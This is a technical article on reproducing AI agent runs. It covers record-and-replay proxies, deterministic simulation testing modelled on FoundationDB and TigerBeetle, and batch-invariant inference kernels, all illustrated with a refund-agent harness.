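Wrapping every boundary by hand takes work, and developers miss some. Mudasiru's tool agrepl instead puts a proxy between the agent and the network. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so the proxy poses as the service, decrypts each request, passes it on and stores it with the reply. The developer starts the agent through agrepl without changing the agent's code. The project page lists Python, Node and Go among the supported languages. To replay a run, agrepl reruns the original command with the network cut off and answers each request from the stored trace.

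Mudasiru tested agrepl on five workloads, with 250 replays in total. He reports a perfect replay fidelity of 1.0 and a median time per step 98.3% lower than in the live runs.

The speedup from replay depends at least as much on the services the agent was waiting for as on the recorder, as hark's developer notes about his own measurements. Replaying a run that had waited 0.9 seconds for its model cut the total time from 1,052 milliseconds to 145, and starting the agent took almost all of the remaining 145. With a slower model, the same recorder would have saved more time.

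The fidelity score is more informative, since it shows that the proxy reliably matches and serves the traffic it recorded. But a network proxy can't record clock readings, random draws, files on the local disk or the order in which threads ran. In the refund example it would miss both clock readings, so a replay the next morning would already go wrong at the first gateway check.

hark therefore adds a second component, loaded into the agent's Python process, that captures clock readings and random draws. It also confines the agent to an isolated network whose only exit is the proxy, so a tool that opens its own connection can't get around the recorder.

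Shell commands are another local input, and recording them without their output is not enough for exact replay. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) re-executed the commands from 111 recorded agent runs on real software issues. Every result matched in 80 runs. The other 31 printed values such as random tokens, or lists whose order depended on a hash table, and half of them had their first mismatch by step 26. A recorder that had stored the output could have returned it unchanged, but that would not have recreated the files the commands wrote.

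### Inputs the recorder misses

One objection to recording is that nobody can be sure the recorder caught everything. Syed and Silaghi tested incomplete recording by deliberately wrapping only some of an agent's calls and using a separate proxy to count all of them. The record lacked 120 tool events when they wrapped only the model calls, and 240 model events when they wrapped only the tool calls. The agents behaved normally both times, so a developer watching the original run would have had no reason to suspect that the log was incomplete.

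An input missing from the record is easier to find in a replay. If the network is off, an unrecorded call to an outside service fails at once, and a strict comparison with the record catches any other missing input that changes what the agent does. A missing input that changes nothing in the replay still goes undetected, which matters more to an auditor than to an engineer looking for a bug.

Bernstein raises a subtler case, in which the provider shortens or rewrites a long prompt before the model reads it. This can't affect the replay, because the reply is already in the log. But the log shows the prompt the harness sent, not the version the model read, so it could mislead someone trying to explain the reply.

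### Parallel calls and streamed replies

If a harness sends two lookups at once, the log must preserve the order in which their results entered the prompt. Matching requests to recorded results by content gives each request the right result whichever is sent first, but the replay must still deliver the results in the recorded order. Matching by position alone fails if the harness sends the requests in the opposite order during replay.

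rr's solution, running one thread at a time, would probably cost an agent little. The harness spends most of its time waiting, and the model and tools can still work in parallel elsewhere. Agent recorders have been slow to deal with the problem all the same. The first version of agentrr leaves out concurrency altogether, and Nakajima leaves open how to order events when several writers share a log.

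Timestamps are a poor substitute for a recorded order. If one lookup starts just after another ends, their timestamps don't show whether the second needed the first one's result. *AgentReplay* (2026), which replays agent traffic to compare the performance of model servers, therefore gets the dependencies between calls from the agent's runtime instead of inferring them from timestamps.

Many model services stream a reply in pieces as the model generates it, and a harness may react before the last piece arrives, for instance by cancelling a reply that has gone wrong. If the replay delivers the whole reply at once, the code that reacts early takes a different path. A recorder on PyPI, the public Python package index, stores and replays a stream piece by piece, which agentrr does not support yet.

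### The size of the log

Recording takes little time compared with a model call. Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds per boundary crossing in Chronicle, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call, though they benchmarked it with a simulated model. A thousand events in hark take up 518 kilobytes, or 79 kilobytes after compression.

Long runs can take much more storage if the recorder saves every request in full, because the harness resends the whole prompt with each call. If a run makes 100 model calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt, the full requests total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Storing only the additions and a hash of each request avoids most of the repetition.

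Replay time also grows with the length of the run. ActiveGraph has no checkpoints, so it replays a run of a million events from the beginning. *Event Sourcing* describes the standard remedy, which is to save occasional snapshots of the state and process only the events after the latest one.

### When the code has changed

The induction assumes that f stays the same, but harness code changes often. If a developer reorders a timer and an activity while a Temporal workflow is waiting, the next replay issues the commands in the wrong order and fails. Temporal lets developers keep old runs on machines that still have the old code, or mark the change so that old runs take the old branch. Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* also describes a test in which developers run new code against the histories of earlier runs before releasing it.

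In that test, Temporal matches an activity by its position, type and ID, but doesn't compare the arguments. If an edit changed the refund from $40 to $400, the replay would accept the request and return the stored result of the $40 payment. This is convenient for a workflow that has to survive an update, since completed work stays completed. But it would hide the changed amount from anyone using the replay to check what the agent did.

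Knowing which edits are safe matters more when a model writes the workflow. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) finds that existing replay systems assume a fixed program and don't define which changes to its source they allow.

*Event Sourcing* proposes that a developer can fix a bug by correcting the code and reprocessing the old events, which brings the state to what it should have been. With agents, this works only while the fix leaves the model's input unchanged. If an engineer moves the refund's expiry to 14:31:00, the replay can use the stored events up to the second gateway check, which now returns "allow", and then the harness requests a payment that never took place. If the fix changes the prompt, the replay runs into a problem at the next model call, because the log has no answer to the new prompt. Chronicle runs such steps live and takes the others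 from the record, so the result is partly a new run.

### Payments made twice

Recovering a program after a crash may repeat a payment, which an exact replay can't do. If the machine crashes after the service has paid but before the receipt reaches the log, the record looks the same as if the payment had never happened, so the recovered program may pay again. *Nexus* (2026) notes that activities in Dapr Workflow, another durable-execution system, can execute more than once for similar reasons. Syed and Silaghi don't promise exactly one outside action per step either. Pollard can safely retry its own database entry, but it can't determine whether repeating the outside action is acceptable.

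The usual protection against duplicate requests is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore a second copy. *Call-Level Revision Contracts* cites a system called LIMBO in which such keys cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. But developers have to attach the keys in advance, which is a problem with agents. *Agent Mesh* (2026) found that its protection against duplicates worked for recovery actions, which the developers had listed beforehand, but failed for a class of action that nobody had listed. A developer can build a key into a refund tool, but can't do so for a shell command that the model makes up during the run and that happens to send an email.

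## The case for simulating the whole system from a seed

Replay can reproduce only runs that have already happened. Suppose the developer of the refund harness had left out the second gateway check. The gateway would approve the refund once, when the model proposed it, and the harness would pay as soon as the order lookup finished. If lookups usually take a second, nearly every run would end correctly, and replaying those runs would not reveal the bug. The harness would pay wrongly only if an approval expired during a lookup, and no event log would contain that case until it happened to a real customer.

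Deterministic simulation testing (DST) looks for such runs in advance. An engineer runs the real program in a simulator with thousands of different seeds. If seed 3 leads to a late refund, running seed 3 again with the same version of the code reproduces the late refund at the same simulated moment, even if nobody recorded the first run.

### The parts of a simulator

The operating system partly determines the order in which an ordinary program does its work, because it can switch between threads at almost any moment. A simulator avoids this by running everything on one thread. The harness, the gateway, the order service and a stand-in for the model each run until they have to wait for something, and then a scheduler picks what runs next. The debugger rr also runs one thread at a time, but it repeats an order of events that occurred on a real machine, while a simulator generates its own.

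A single pseudorandom generator, started from the seed, supplies every choice the simulator makes. It determines how long the lookup takes, which of two simultaneous events goes first and whether a message gets lost. Time is virtual, so a run with an hour of waiting can finish in milliseconds.

The simulation replaces the network, the disk and outside services with objects in memory. These accept the same calls as the real ones, but the tester can make them misbehave. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (2024) gives the example of a program that reads a file in blocks of 4,096 bytes and always copies the whole block, even if the disk returned fewer bytes. A simulated disk that returns a random number of bytes soon exposes the mistake.

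The tester also writes invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout a run, such as "no refund is paid after its approval expires". The simulator checks them as it goes. In pseudocode, with the refund example's order lookup included, the whole thing looks like this:

```
simulate(seed):
    rng   = generator(seed)
    clock = 14:29:50
    queue = empty

    schedule(delay, action):
        add (clock + delay, rng.next(), action) to queue

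    lookup_order(id):
        schedule(rng.between(0 s, 20 s), deliver order to harness)

    schedule(0 s, start harness)
    while queue is not empty:
        (clock, tie, action) = take earliest entry from queue
        action()
        if any invariant is false:
            report seed and clock, then stop
```

The harness's own code runs inside `action()`. When it requests an order, the simulator draws a delay and puts the delivery in the queue. When the loop reaches that entry, the clock jumps to the delivery time. The random number in the middle of each entry breaks ties, so events due at the same moment run in different sequences under different seeds. A real simulator also needs a time limit, because some bugs keep a program running forever.

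All of this fails if any code gets a value from outside the simulator, for the same reasons that an incomplete record spoils a replay. An easy check is to run a seed twice and compare the results. According to *testing distributed systems w deterministic simulation 2014*, a listener's notes on an early talk about the method, the developers of the database FoundationDB did this with about 1% of their simulations.

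### A database that began as a simulation

FoundationDB stores data across many machines for companies including Apple and Snowflake. It has to survive crashes and network failures without losing or mixing up data, and the bugs that break it may appear only after several failures in a particular order. *FoundationDB*, a paper first published at the SIGMOD database conference in 2021, explains that the team built the simulator before the database. According to a listener's notes, only the simulation existed for a couple of years.

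The team wrote a C++ extension called Flow so that highly concurrent code could run deterministically on one thread. A whole cluster of simulated machines fits in one process. In production, a thin layer connects the same code to the real disk, network and clock, so there is no separate test version that can drift away from the deployed program. Baiardi and colleagues object to similar duplication in their own field, where developers often maintain one version of an agent for the simulator and another for deployment.

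*Testing Distributed Systems w/ Deterministic Simulation*, Wilson's 2014 talk behind those notes, lists the failures the team could simulate, from a full disk to the loss of an entire data centre. Random failures alone don't explore the system's possible states very well. If the simulator breaks too much at once, every run reaches the same few emergency states, so the team tuned the fault rates to avoid this. Each run also uses a randomly chosen cluster size, workload, settings and subset of possible faults.

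At many places in the database's own code, the simulator may also trigger behaviour that is unusual but permitted, such as returning an error from an operation that almost always succeeds. The team calls this technique "buggification". Developers can also mark a condition they want the tests to reach, such as a full buffer, and count how many runs reach it. If none do, they change the faults or the workload.

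FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes an informal competition among its engineers to invent the failure that found the hardest bugs. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", stops the network connections of a random group of machines one at a time over a few seconds, then restores them one at a time in a different random order. The page also reports that FoundationDB runs tens of thousands of simulations every night, with about ten hours of cluster time simulated in each hour of testing. It estimates the total as equivalent to roughly a trillion CPU-hours, but that figure is adjusted upward because the simulated failures are harsher than real ones, so it doesn't measure computing time spent.

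*FoundationDB* reports that Apple's CloudKit ran the database for more than 500,000 disk-years without any data corruption. There is no comparison group, and engineers careful enough to write their own simulator might have produced a reliable database without it. The way the team used the simulator is better evidence of what it contributed. When a bug first appeared in production, the developers almost always improved the simulator until it reproduced the bug, and only then started debugging. They also rewrote major subsystems from scratch, which they say would often have seemed too risky without simulation.

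### Faults that go away too soon

TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, has a simulator called the VOPR. It runs the real database code for several replicas in one process, with simulated storage and networking, and covers in minutes what might take months to occur in production. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) divides the invariants into safety and liveness. A safety invariant requires that something bad never happens, such as two replicas committing different requests at the same place in the log. A liveness invariant requires that something good eventually happens, such as a response to every request while a majority of replicas are up.

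Random faults test safety well but liveness badly, because the simulator tends to repair whatever it breaks. TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) describes a bug that the simulator missed for this reason. Replica A was missing log entries 5 and 6. Replica B had only entry 6, and replica C had only entry 5. A alternated strictly between the other two when requesting its missing entries, and happened to send every request for entry 5 to B and every request for entry 6 to C. A could have continued like this forever, but in the old simulator it would eventually crash and restart, which reset the alternation and ended the deadlock before any test failed.

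TigerBeetle's developers therefore added a second phase. After a period of random faults, the simulator picks a majority of replicas, repairs them and the connections between them, and makes every other failure permanent. The healthy majority must then finish all the work. FoundationDB's developers found the same effect by accident. When they separated one component from another that restarted often, they discovered several old bugs in the first component that the restarts had been masking.

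Agents have an equivalent, since many harnesses retry failed calls. If a simulated order service always recovers within a minute, a harness with no limit on its retries passes every test. A tester can make the outage permanent and require the harness to tell the customer within, say, ten minutes that it couldn't complete the refund. *Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026), a consultant's blog post, recommends this division for agents in general. The first phase includes provider errors, denied permissions and cancellations, and in the second the agent must finish or fail cleanly.

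### Making the whole machine deterministic

Few teams will write a language extension to test their program, and the approach is harder in some languages. Polar Signals, a company that uses Go, had to modify the Go runtime because Go is designed to randomise the order in which it schedules concurrent tasks. FoundationDB's simulator also can't test third-party libraries or any other code outside Flow, so the team largely avoided dependencies.

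Antithesis, which Wilson now runs, puts the determinism in its hypervisor, the software that runs a virtual machine. This makes the entire simulated computer deterministic, so customers can test their software unmodified. Pshenichkin's *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?* explains that all of a customer's programs run in containers inside one virtual machine. That machine uses only one processor core, which removes races between cores. A server with 96 cores runs 96 separate experiments.

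When a program in the virtual machine reads a clock, the hypervisor returns a virtual time calculated from what the machine has done so far. The natural way to calculate it is to count completed instructions, but Pshenichkin's team ran into the same late interrupts and unreliable counters as the developers of rr. Intel's counter miscounted about one instruction in a trillion. Antithesis found workarounds but keeps the system proprietary. Brink (2026) describes another attempt at such a hypervisor, which uses the processor's performance counters to stop at exact instruction counts.

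The virtual machine receives random seeds and commands through a special instruction, and the hypervisor can also interrupt the machine to push an action into it. Each input is a point where the run could have gone differently. Antithesis can return to any of these points and supply another input without starting over. In the refund example, a tester could return to the moment just after the gateway's approval and try twenty different lookup times.

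*Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference* offers some of the best evidence for the method, because it includes a comparison. Jesse evaluated Antithesis for the database company MongoDB in 2020. One replication bug had appeared only once in tens of thousands of hours of stress testing, and Antithesis found it and several other rare bugs reliably in about 24 hours. The 24 hours are wall-clock time, probably on many cores, so a speedup can't be calculated from the two figures, but a bug is far easier to fix when it appears every day instead of once in years.

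A hypervisor has less access to a program's logic than a simulator written by the program's own developers, a difference TigerBeetle emphasizes. The VOPR can look inside each replica and check, for example, that a data block still missing after repairs is missing on every replica, while a test through the public interface can check only whether the database answers. The gap is probably narrower than TigerBeetle suggests, because Antithesis customers can put assertions in their own code.

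In April 2026 Antithesis (2026) announced tools that let coding agents use its platform without human help. One of them, described in Antithesis' *agent skills*, has the agent write test workloads and add assertions to a codebase. These tools test the code that an agent writes and don't simulate the agent's own session. A harness is ordinary software and could also run inside the virtual machine, but Antithesis customers would have to simulate a model that runs on a provider's servers, as they do any service outside the virtual machine.

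### A harness with a stand-in model

To simulate an agent run, the tester replaces the model with a component that takes a prompt and returns a reply after a simulated delay. The replies can come from three sources.

A scripted model returns a fixed list of replies, such as "propose a $40 refund" followed by a closing message. This suits a test that keeps the conversation the same and varies the timing. A model that returns recorded replies gives more realistic text, but the replies may no longer fit the prompt once a fault changes the conversation. A seeded model draws each reply from a set the tester has prepared. The set can include a refund for the wrong amount, a call to a tool that doesn't exist, the same proposal twice or a reply that breaks off halfway.

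A stand-in shouldn't return pure nonsense, because the harness would reject it and the code behind the parser would never run. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that the parts of harnesses that depend on model replies are widely under-tested, and that reaching them requires a setup in which several components fit together. Its remedy is a test generator that works from explicit contracts that specify the expected data structures and what must happen before each step.

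*Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST* (2025) shows that the approach works on an agent product without a special language or hypervisor. The test replaces all input and output of the component that runs the agent's conversations, and installs fake timers. It then generates sequences of user actions (sending a message, cancelling, resuming and waiting) while the simulated model service and tools reply with random faults and delays. Cancellation is a good target because a user can cancel at any point in a run, and a simulator can try thousands of those points while a human tester will try only a few.

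Crashes need the same treatment. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes killing the agent at five points in a task, from before the work starts until after its completion is safely stored. The hardest case is a crash after a payment but before the harness stores the receipt, because the harness's log can't show that the payment happened. The simulated payment service keeps its ledger in the simulator's memory, so after the restart an invariant can count the payments there and fail the run if there are two. The same invariant catches a harness that pays twice because the network delivered the order details twice.

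*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a routine that uses a scripted provider, a fake clock and a relay that injects one named fault per request, such as a stalled reply or a rate limit. The developers first record what the harness does in every scenario. They then break the code on purpose, one change at a time, until the recording catches every change, and they confirm that three runs produce byte-identical results. They start restructuring the harness only after these checks.

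### The refund paid too late

Now take the refund harness without its second check and run it in the simulator above. Each run starts at 14:29:50, and the stand-in model proposes the refund at once. The approval expires at 14:30:00. The lookup takes between 0 and 20 seconds, depending on the seed, and payment follows immediately. The invariant is that no payment happens at or after the expiry. Three invented seeds might give these results:

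| Seed | Lookup time | Lookup ends | Flawed harness | Harness with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 seconds | 14:29:53.2 | Paid in time | Paid in time |
| 2 | 8.7 seconds | 14:29:58.7 | Paid in time | Paid in time |
| 3 | 12.4 seconds | 14:30:02.4 | Paid after expiry | Denied |

With seed 3, the gateway allows the refund at 14:29:50 and the harness pays it at 14:30:02.4. The invariant fails, and the simulator reports the seed. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks a condition and acts on it later, when the condition may no longer hold. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it as a security weakness of agents, since an attacker can change something between two tool calls.

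The simulator found the bug quickly because every run started ten seconds before the deadline. In production the bug might be rare. If each approval lasts an hour, requests arrive evenly throughout that hour and the lookup takes one second on average, then about one refund in 3,600 will be late because the approval expires during the lookup. A shop that handles a hundred such refunds a day would pay one late about every five weeks, with no error message and no complaint from the customer. At ten milliseconds per run, the simulator can complete 3,600 runs in 36 seconds. The tester can also make the bug more common by choosing harsher conditions. If requests arrive evenly over the last minute and lookups take anything from 0 to 60 seconds, half of all runs fail.

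Restoring the second check fixes seed 3, but an approval can still expire while the payment service is processing the request. Whether that is a bug depends on what the shop means by "expires", and somebody has to decide that before writing the invariant. If the deadline applies to the payment itself, the payment service has to check the expiry and pay in a single step. *Mind the Gap* tested a related defence that fuses tool calls and found that it substantially narrowed the attack window.

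### When the code changes

A seed identifies a run only together with the exact code that ran. Suppose the generator for seed 3 produces 0.15, 0.62 and 0.40, and the lookup uses the second number. The delay is 0.62 × 20 = 12.4 seconds, and the refund is late. A developer then adds a random pause earlier in the harness that draws from the same generator. The lookup now gets the third number, 0.40, and takes 8 seconds. If the pause is short enough, the refund is on time and seed 3 passes, even though the bug is still there.

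Some edits don't disturb the replay. FoundationDB's developers note that extra logging generally doesn't change the order of events, so they can add it and run the same failure again. The second gateway check doesn't disturb the replay either, because it reads the clock and draws no random number. Wilson wrote in a 2014 abstract that repeating a failure gives "confidence when a bug has been fixed", which is true as long as the fix doesn't change the random draws. Giving each component its own random number generator limits how many of those draws an edit can change.

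The usual advice for a bug worth remembering is to turn the seed into an ordinary test that states the conditions explicitly. Here, the test would specify a request at 14:29:50 and a lookup that takes 12.4 seconds, and those values would stay the same even if the generator changes.

### Ten thousand passing seeds

Even when the simulator can produce the conditions for a bug, the seeds may miss it by chance. If a bug appears in one run out of 3,600, the chance that 10,000 independent seeds all miss it is (1 − 1/3,600)^10,000, or about 6%. Running more seeds quickly lowers that chance, but it doesn't help with a bug that the simulator cannot produce. For example, the flawed refund harness will pass on every seed if every simulated request arrives with at least half an hour left and no lookup takes more than a minute.

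TigerBeetle's developers are about as experienced with simulators as anyone, but their tests still missed a bug. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) describes how the company hired Kyle Kingsbury to test the database with Jepsen, a tool that works through the public interface. Jepsen created a transfer, searched for it a few minutes later and got an empty result. Four of TigerBeetle's own random testers ran queries, and none had found the bug.

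The bug appeared only when a query combined two conditions and the database had to skip ahead in one of the two sorted lists of matches it was comparing. To keep the checking simple, the VOPR's developers had given each simulated transfer a set of field values that always went together, so the lists always lined up and the database never had to skip. Once the developers generated random records and queries and checked the results against a detailed model of the database, the bug was trivial to reproduce.

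Wilson, quoted in *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?*, says it is "terrifyingly easy" to build a simulator that appears to test a lot but explores very little. He says most of FoundationDB's work on its simulator went into finding out what the tests weren't covering. It helps to count how often the runs reach the cases that matter. For the refund harness, a tester would count the runs in which an approval expired during the lookup, and be suspicious if there were none. It is even better to break the code deliberately and see whether the tests notice. If a tester deletes the second gateway check and every seed still passes, the delays or the invariants are too weak.

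### Wrong about the world

A simulator also contains its author's beliefs about the outside world, which can be wrong. *FoundationDB* reports several bugs that arose because the real operating system guaranteed less than the team had believed. A simulated disk built on the same beliefs would have hidden these bugs. In the refund simulator, the order service might always return the latest status, while the real one sometimes returns data that is a few seconds old.

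A simulation with correct rules can still mislead if it is too coarse. Baiardi and colleagues tested one drone-coordination program with several ways of dividing an agent's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting into simulated events, and some of the divisions gave misleading results. A harness simulator that treats the lookup and the payment as one event would have the same problem, because nothing could expire between them.

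Testing in a real environment is the only remedy. TigerBeetle's *November in TigerLand* (2024) warns that "silence of the VOPR doesn't guarantee total absence of bugs" and introduces a second tool, Vortex, which runs the finished program on a real operating system, network and disk while injecting crashes. Vortex can't speed up time, so it tests far fewer scenarios in the same time.

The stand-in model is the least faithful part of a simulated agent, but how much this matters depends on what is being tested. A rule such as "no payment after expiry" should hold whatever the model replies, so the stand-in doesn't have to resemble a real model, and one that behaves worse is more useful. The test can still miss a failure if it depends on a kind of reply that the tester never thought to include. A stand-in with made-up reply frequencies can't show how often the agent offers refunds to customers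 who aren't entitled to them, because that depends on how often the real model gives each reply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* adds one small run with a real model for each model family, which is enough to catch a misunderstanding about a provider's interface but far too small to estimate how a model behaves.

Testers can also keep the real model and simulate only its surroundings, as Meta's platform does. *AgentCheck* (2026) takes a lighter approach. It runs the agent with a live model and alters the tools' replies to introduce twelve types of fault, including failed calls, bad data and security attacks. This shows how a real model reacts to a broken tool, which no stand-in can. But the seed then fixes only the surroundings, so a failure may not recur when the tester reruns the same seed unless the model gives the same reply to the same prompt.

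## The case for making model inference itself reproducible

A replay returns the model's recorded replies, and a simulator usually replaces the model with a stand-in. If the same prompt and seed always produced the same tokens, both could use a live model.

Suppose the shop in the refund example runs its own model and can make it return exactly the same output for the same input. Someone who doubts the log can give the model the recorded prompt again and check that it proposes the same $40 refund, word for word. If an engineer edits the harness and the replay then needs an answer that wasn't stored, the live model can continue from there, and a colleague who repeats the experiment gets the same continuation. A simulator can also run the real model and still reproduce a failure from its seed.

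Reproducible inference would also help with everyday debugging. An engineer who edits one line of a prompt and then sees a different tool call can't normally tell whether the edit caused it. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 188 prompts from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. For two of the prompts, the model produced a different function call when only the batch (the group of requests that the server processes together) changed.

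*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) makes a similar case about how models are built. Nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an auditor has to check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows the consequence with two sums that ought to be equal:

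(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. The format keeps about 16 digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 changes nothing. In the second sum, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept. The lab also took 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives, and summed the eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the lab got 102 different results.

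A model computes its scores from enormous numbers of such sums, so the scores can change if the order of addition changes. Thinking Machines Lab found that the routines a model uses to generate text normally fix this order in advance, according to the size of the batch. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most models, therefore gives exactly the same bits every time. A popular explanation for why the order changes, that a GPU adds partial results in whatever order its many cores finish, is mostly wrong.

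*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If a request is alone in its batch, the GPU splits the sum between two of its processors to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four requests, each processor has enough work without splitting sums, so the GPU computes ((a + b) + c) + d. With a = 1e20, b = 0, c = −1e20 and d = 0.1, the split sum gives 0 and the other gives 0.1. With realistic numbers, the two results differ only in their last digits, for the same reason.

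The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests gives the same results. But a customer controls only one request in the set, and the rest depend on how busy the service is at that moment.

### From the last digit to a different run

A difference in the last digit changes the reply only if two tokens have almost the same score. Qi and colleagues found such a case in the model Qwen3-8B. At step 280 of a reply, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, and it swapped places with its closest competitor. This was the smallest possible change for a number of that size in the 16-bit format they used. Because the model was running at temperature 0, it wrote a different word and then continued from a different text.

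*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly replies to the same request diverge. The researchers sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again while the server grouped requests as they arrived. Most pairs of replies matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most had almost no further run of matching tokens. In an agent, the effects spread further because the altered text may contain a tool call.

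Batching is the main cause of these differences but not the only one. In the case Qi and colleagues found, the request was alone in its batch every time. The variation came from an attention routine in NVIDIA's cuDNN library that gave different results on identical input, and it disappeared when they switched the routine off. An operator therefore has to test the individual routines before relying on any method that addresses only batching.

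### Sampling with a seed

Random sampling at temperatures above 0 is a separate source of variation that is much easier to control, because reusing the seed reproduces the random draws.

SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has a sampler that derives a noise value for each token from the seed, adds the noise to the token's score and takes the highest total. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for the temperature, it picks the token with the largest value of

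zᵢ/T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

and uᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the seed determines. This particular kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, selects each token with exactly the probability P(i) given by the usual sampling formula.

Suppose the refund agent is choosing between "refund", with a score of 2.0, and "store credit", with a score of 1.5, each treated as one token. The temperature is 1, and the seed gives u = 0.30 for the refund and 0.60 for the credit. The resulting noise values are −0.19 and 0.67, so the totals are 1.81 and 2.17, and the agent offers store credit. It will do so every time it runs with this seed unless the scores shift enough to close the gap of 0.36. Rounding errors are far smaller than that, but over thousands of tokens some totals will be close enough for rounding to change which is higher, so a seed alone can't guarantee the same reply.

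The random numbers also have to be tied to the request. If they are tied to a position in the batch, a request that changes position when its neighbour finishes gets different numbers. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by storing the generator's state with each request.

### A thousand answers about Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0 and with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

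The lab then replaced the GPU routines, which engineers call kernels, with batch-invariant ones. A batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same numerical result whatever the size of the batch and wherever the request sits in it. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, let F be the kernel, X a batch of n requests and X′ a batch of m requests. Then F is batch-invariant if

xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ

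for all batch sizes n and m and all positions i and j.

Only three kinds of operation needed new kernels: normalisation, which rescales intermediate values; matrix multiplication; and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. These are the only operations that add up many numbers. For normalisation and matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to divide the work the same way for every batch size, even when another way would be faster.

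Attention over a long text is too slow unless several processors split the work, and the usual kernels choose the number of pieces according to the load. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, so the sums are always divided at the same places.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The lab measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, running on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, another open-source server, generated 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds. An improvement to the attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, which is 62% longer than the standard version and a 38% loss of throughput.

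Other developers adopted the method quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's deterministic mode. vLLM also has a batch-invariant mode. An earlier version of its *Batch Invariance* documentation listed support only for NVIDIA's H-series and B-series chips, but the current documentation adds older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel.

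Much of the demand comes from training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another updates the model from them, but rounding differences cause the two programs to compute different probabilities for the same answer. In the lab's experiment, training collapsed partway through when this mismatch was left uncorrected, but ran smoothly without a correction when both programs produced bit-identical results. AI companies therefore have a reason to pay for reproducible inference even if auditors don't ask for it.

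### Paying only for the requests that need it

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every customer's requests to provide a guarantee that few customers want. In one test, a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When the reply to one of the eleven had to be deterministic, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

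The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them afterwards. Suppose it checks four positions at a time. It starts from a token already known to be reliable and generates the next three in whatever batch is running. It then feeds all four tokens through the same model in a single pass. This pass always has the same size, so the GPU always adds in the same order and the pass yields the reliable choice for each position.

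If the three new tokens match the reliable choices, the server keeps them, along with a fourth that the checking pass produced. If the second one differs, the server keeps the first, takes the checked version of the second, discards the third and continues from there. Each check yields at least one new token, so generation can't stall, and the customer receives only checked tokens. The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass, since small differences in them could affect later tokens.

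LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second when one of eleven requests was deterministic. It checks only deterministic requests, but in the prototype each check briefly pauses the others too.

LLM-42 depends on mismatches being rare. When Gond and colleagues ran large sets of requests and made every request deterministic, the server regenerated at most 11% of the tokens. Zhao and colleagues, who have a competing system, got worse results when they tested LLM-42. Rejected tokens from the fast path made up 18% of the total for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-32B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tiny difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through, which changes the calculation by much more than a rounding error. They also found LLM-42 slower than batch-invariant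 kernels when every request had to be deterministic.

LLM-42 can't yet reuse earlier computation when an agent resends its conversation with the next call. In SGLang's deterministic mode, support for such reuse depends on which attention kernel the operator selects, according to the project's *Deterministic Inference*. A method that shows little overhead on single questions may therefore add much more in a session with a hundred tool calls.

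### Writing better kernels

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters whose developers made all the kernels batch-invariant. They wrote two attention kernels. One handles each text on a single processor within the GPU, which is efficient when there are enough texts to occupy all the processors. The other spreads one text over several processors when some would otherwise be idle. Both add numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them and still produce bit-for-bit identical results.

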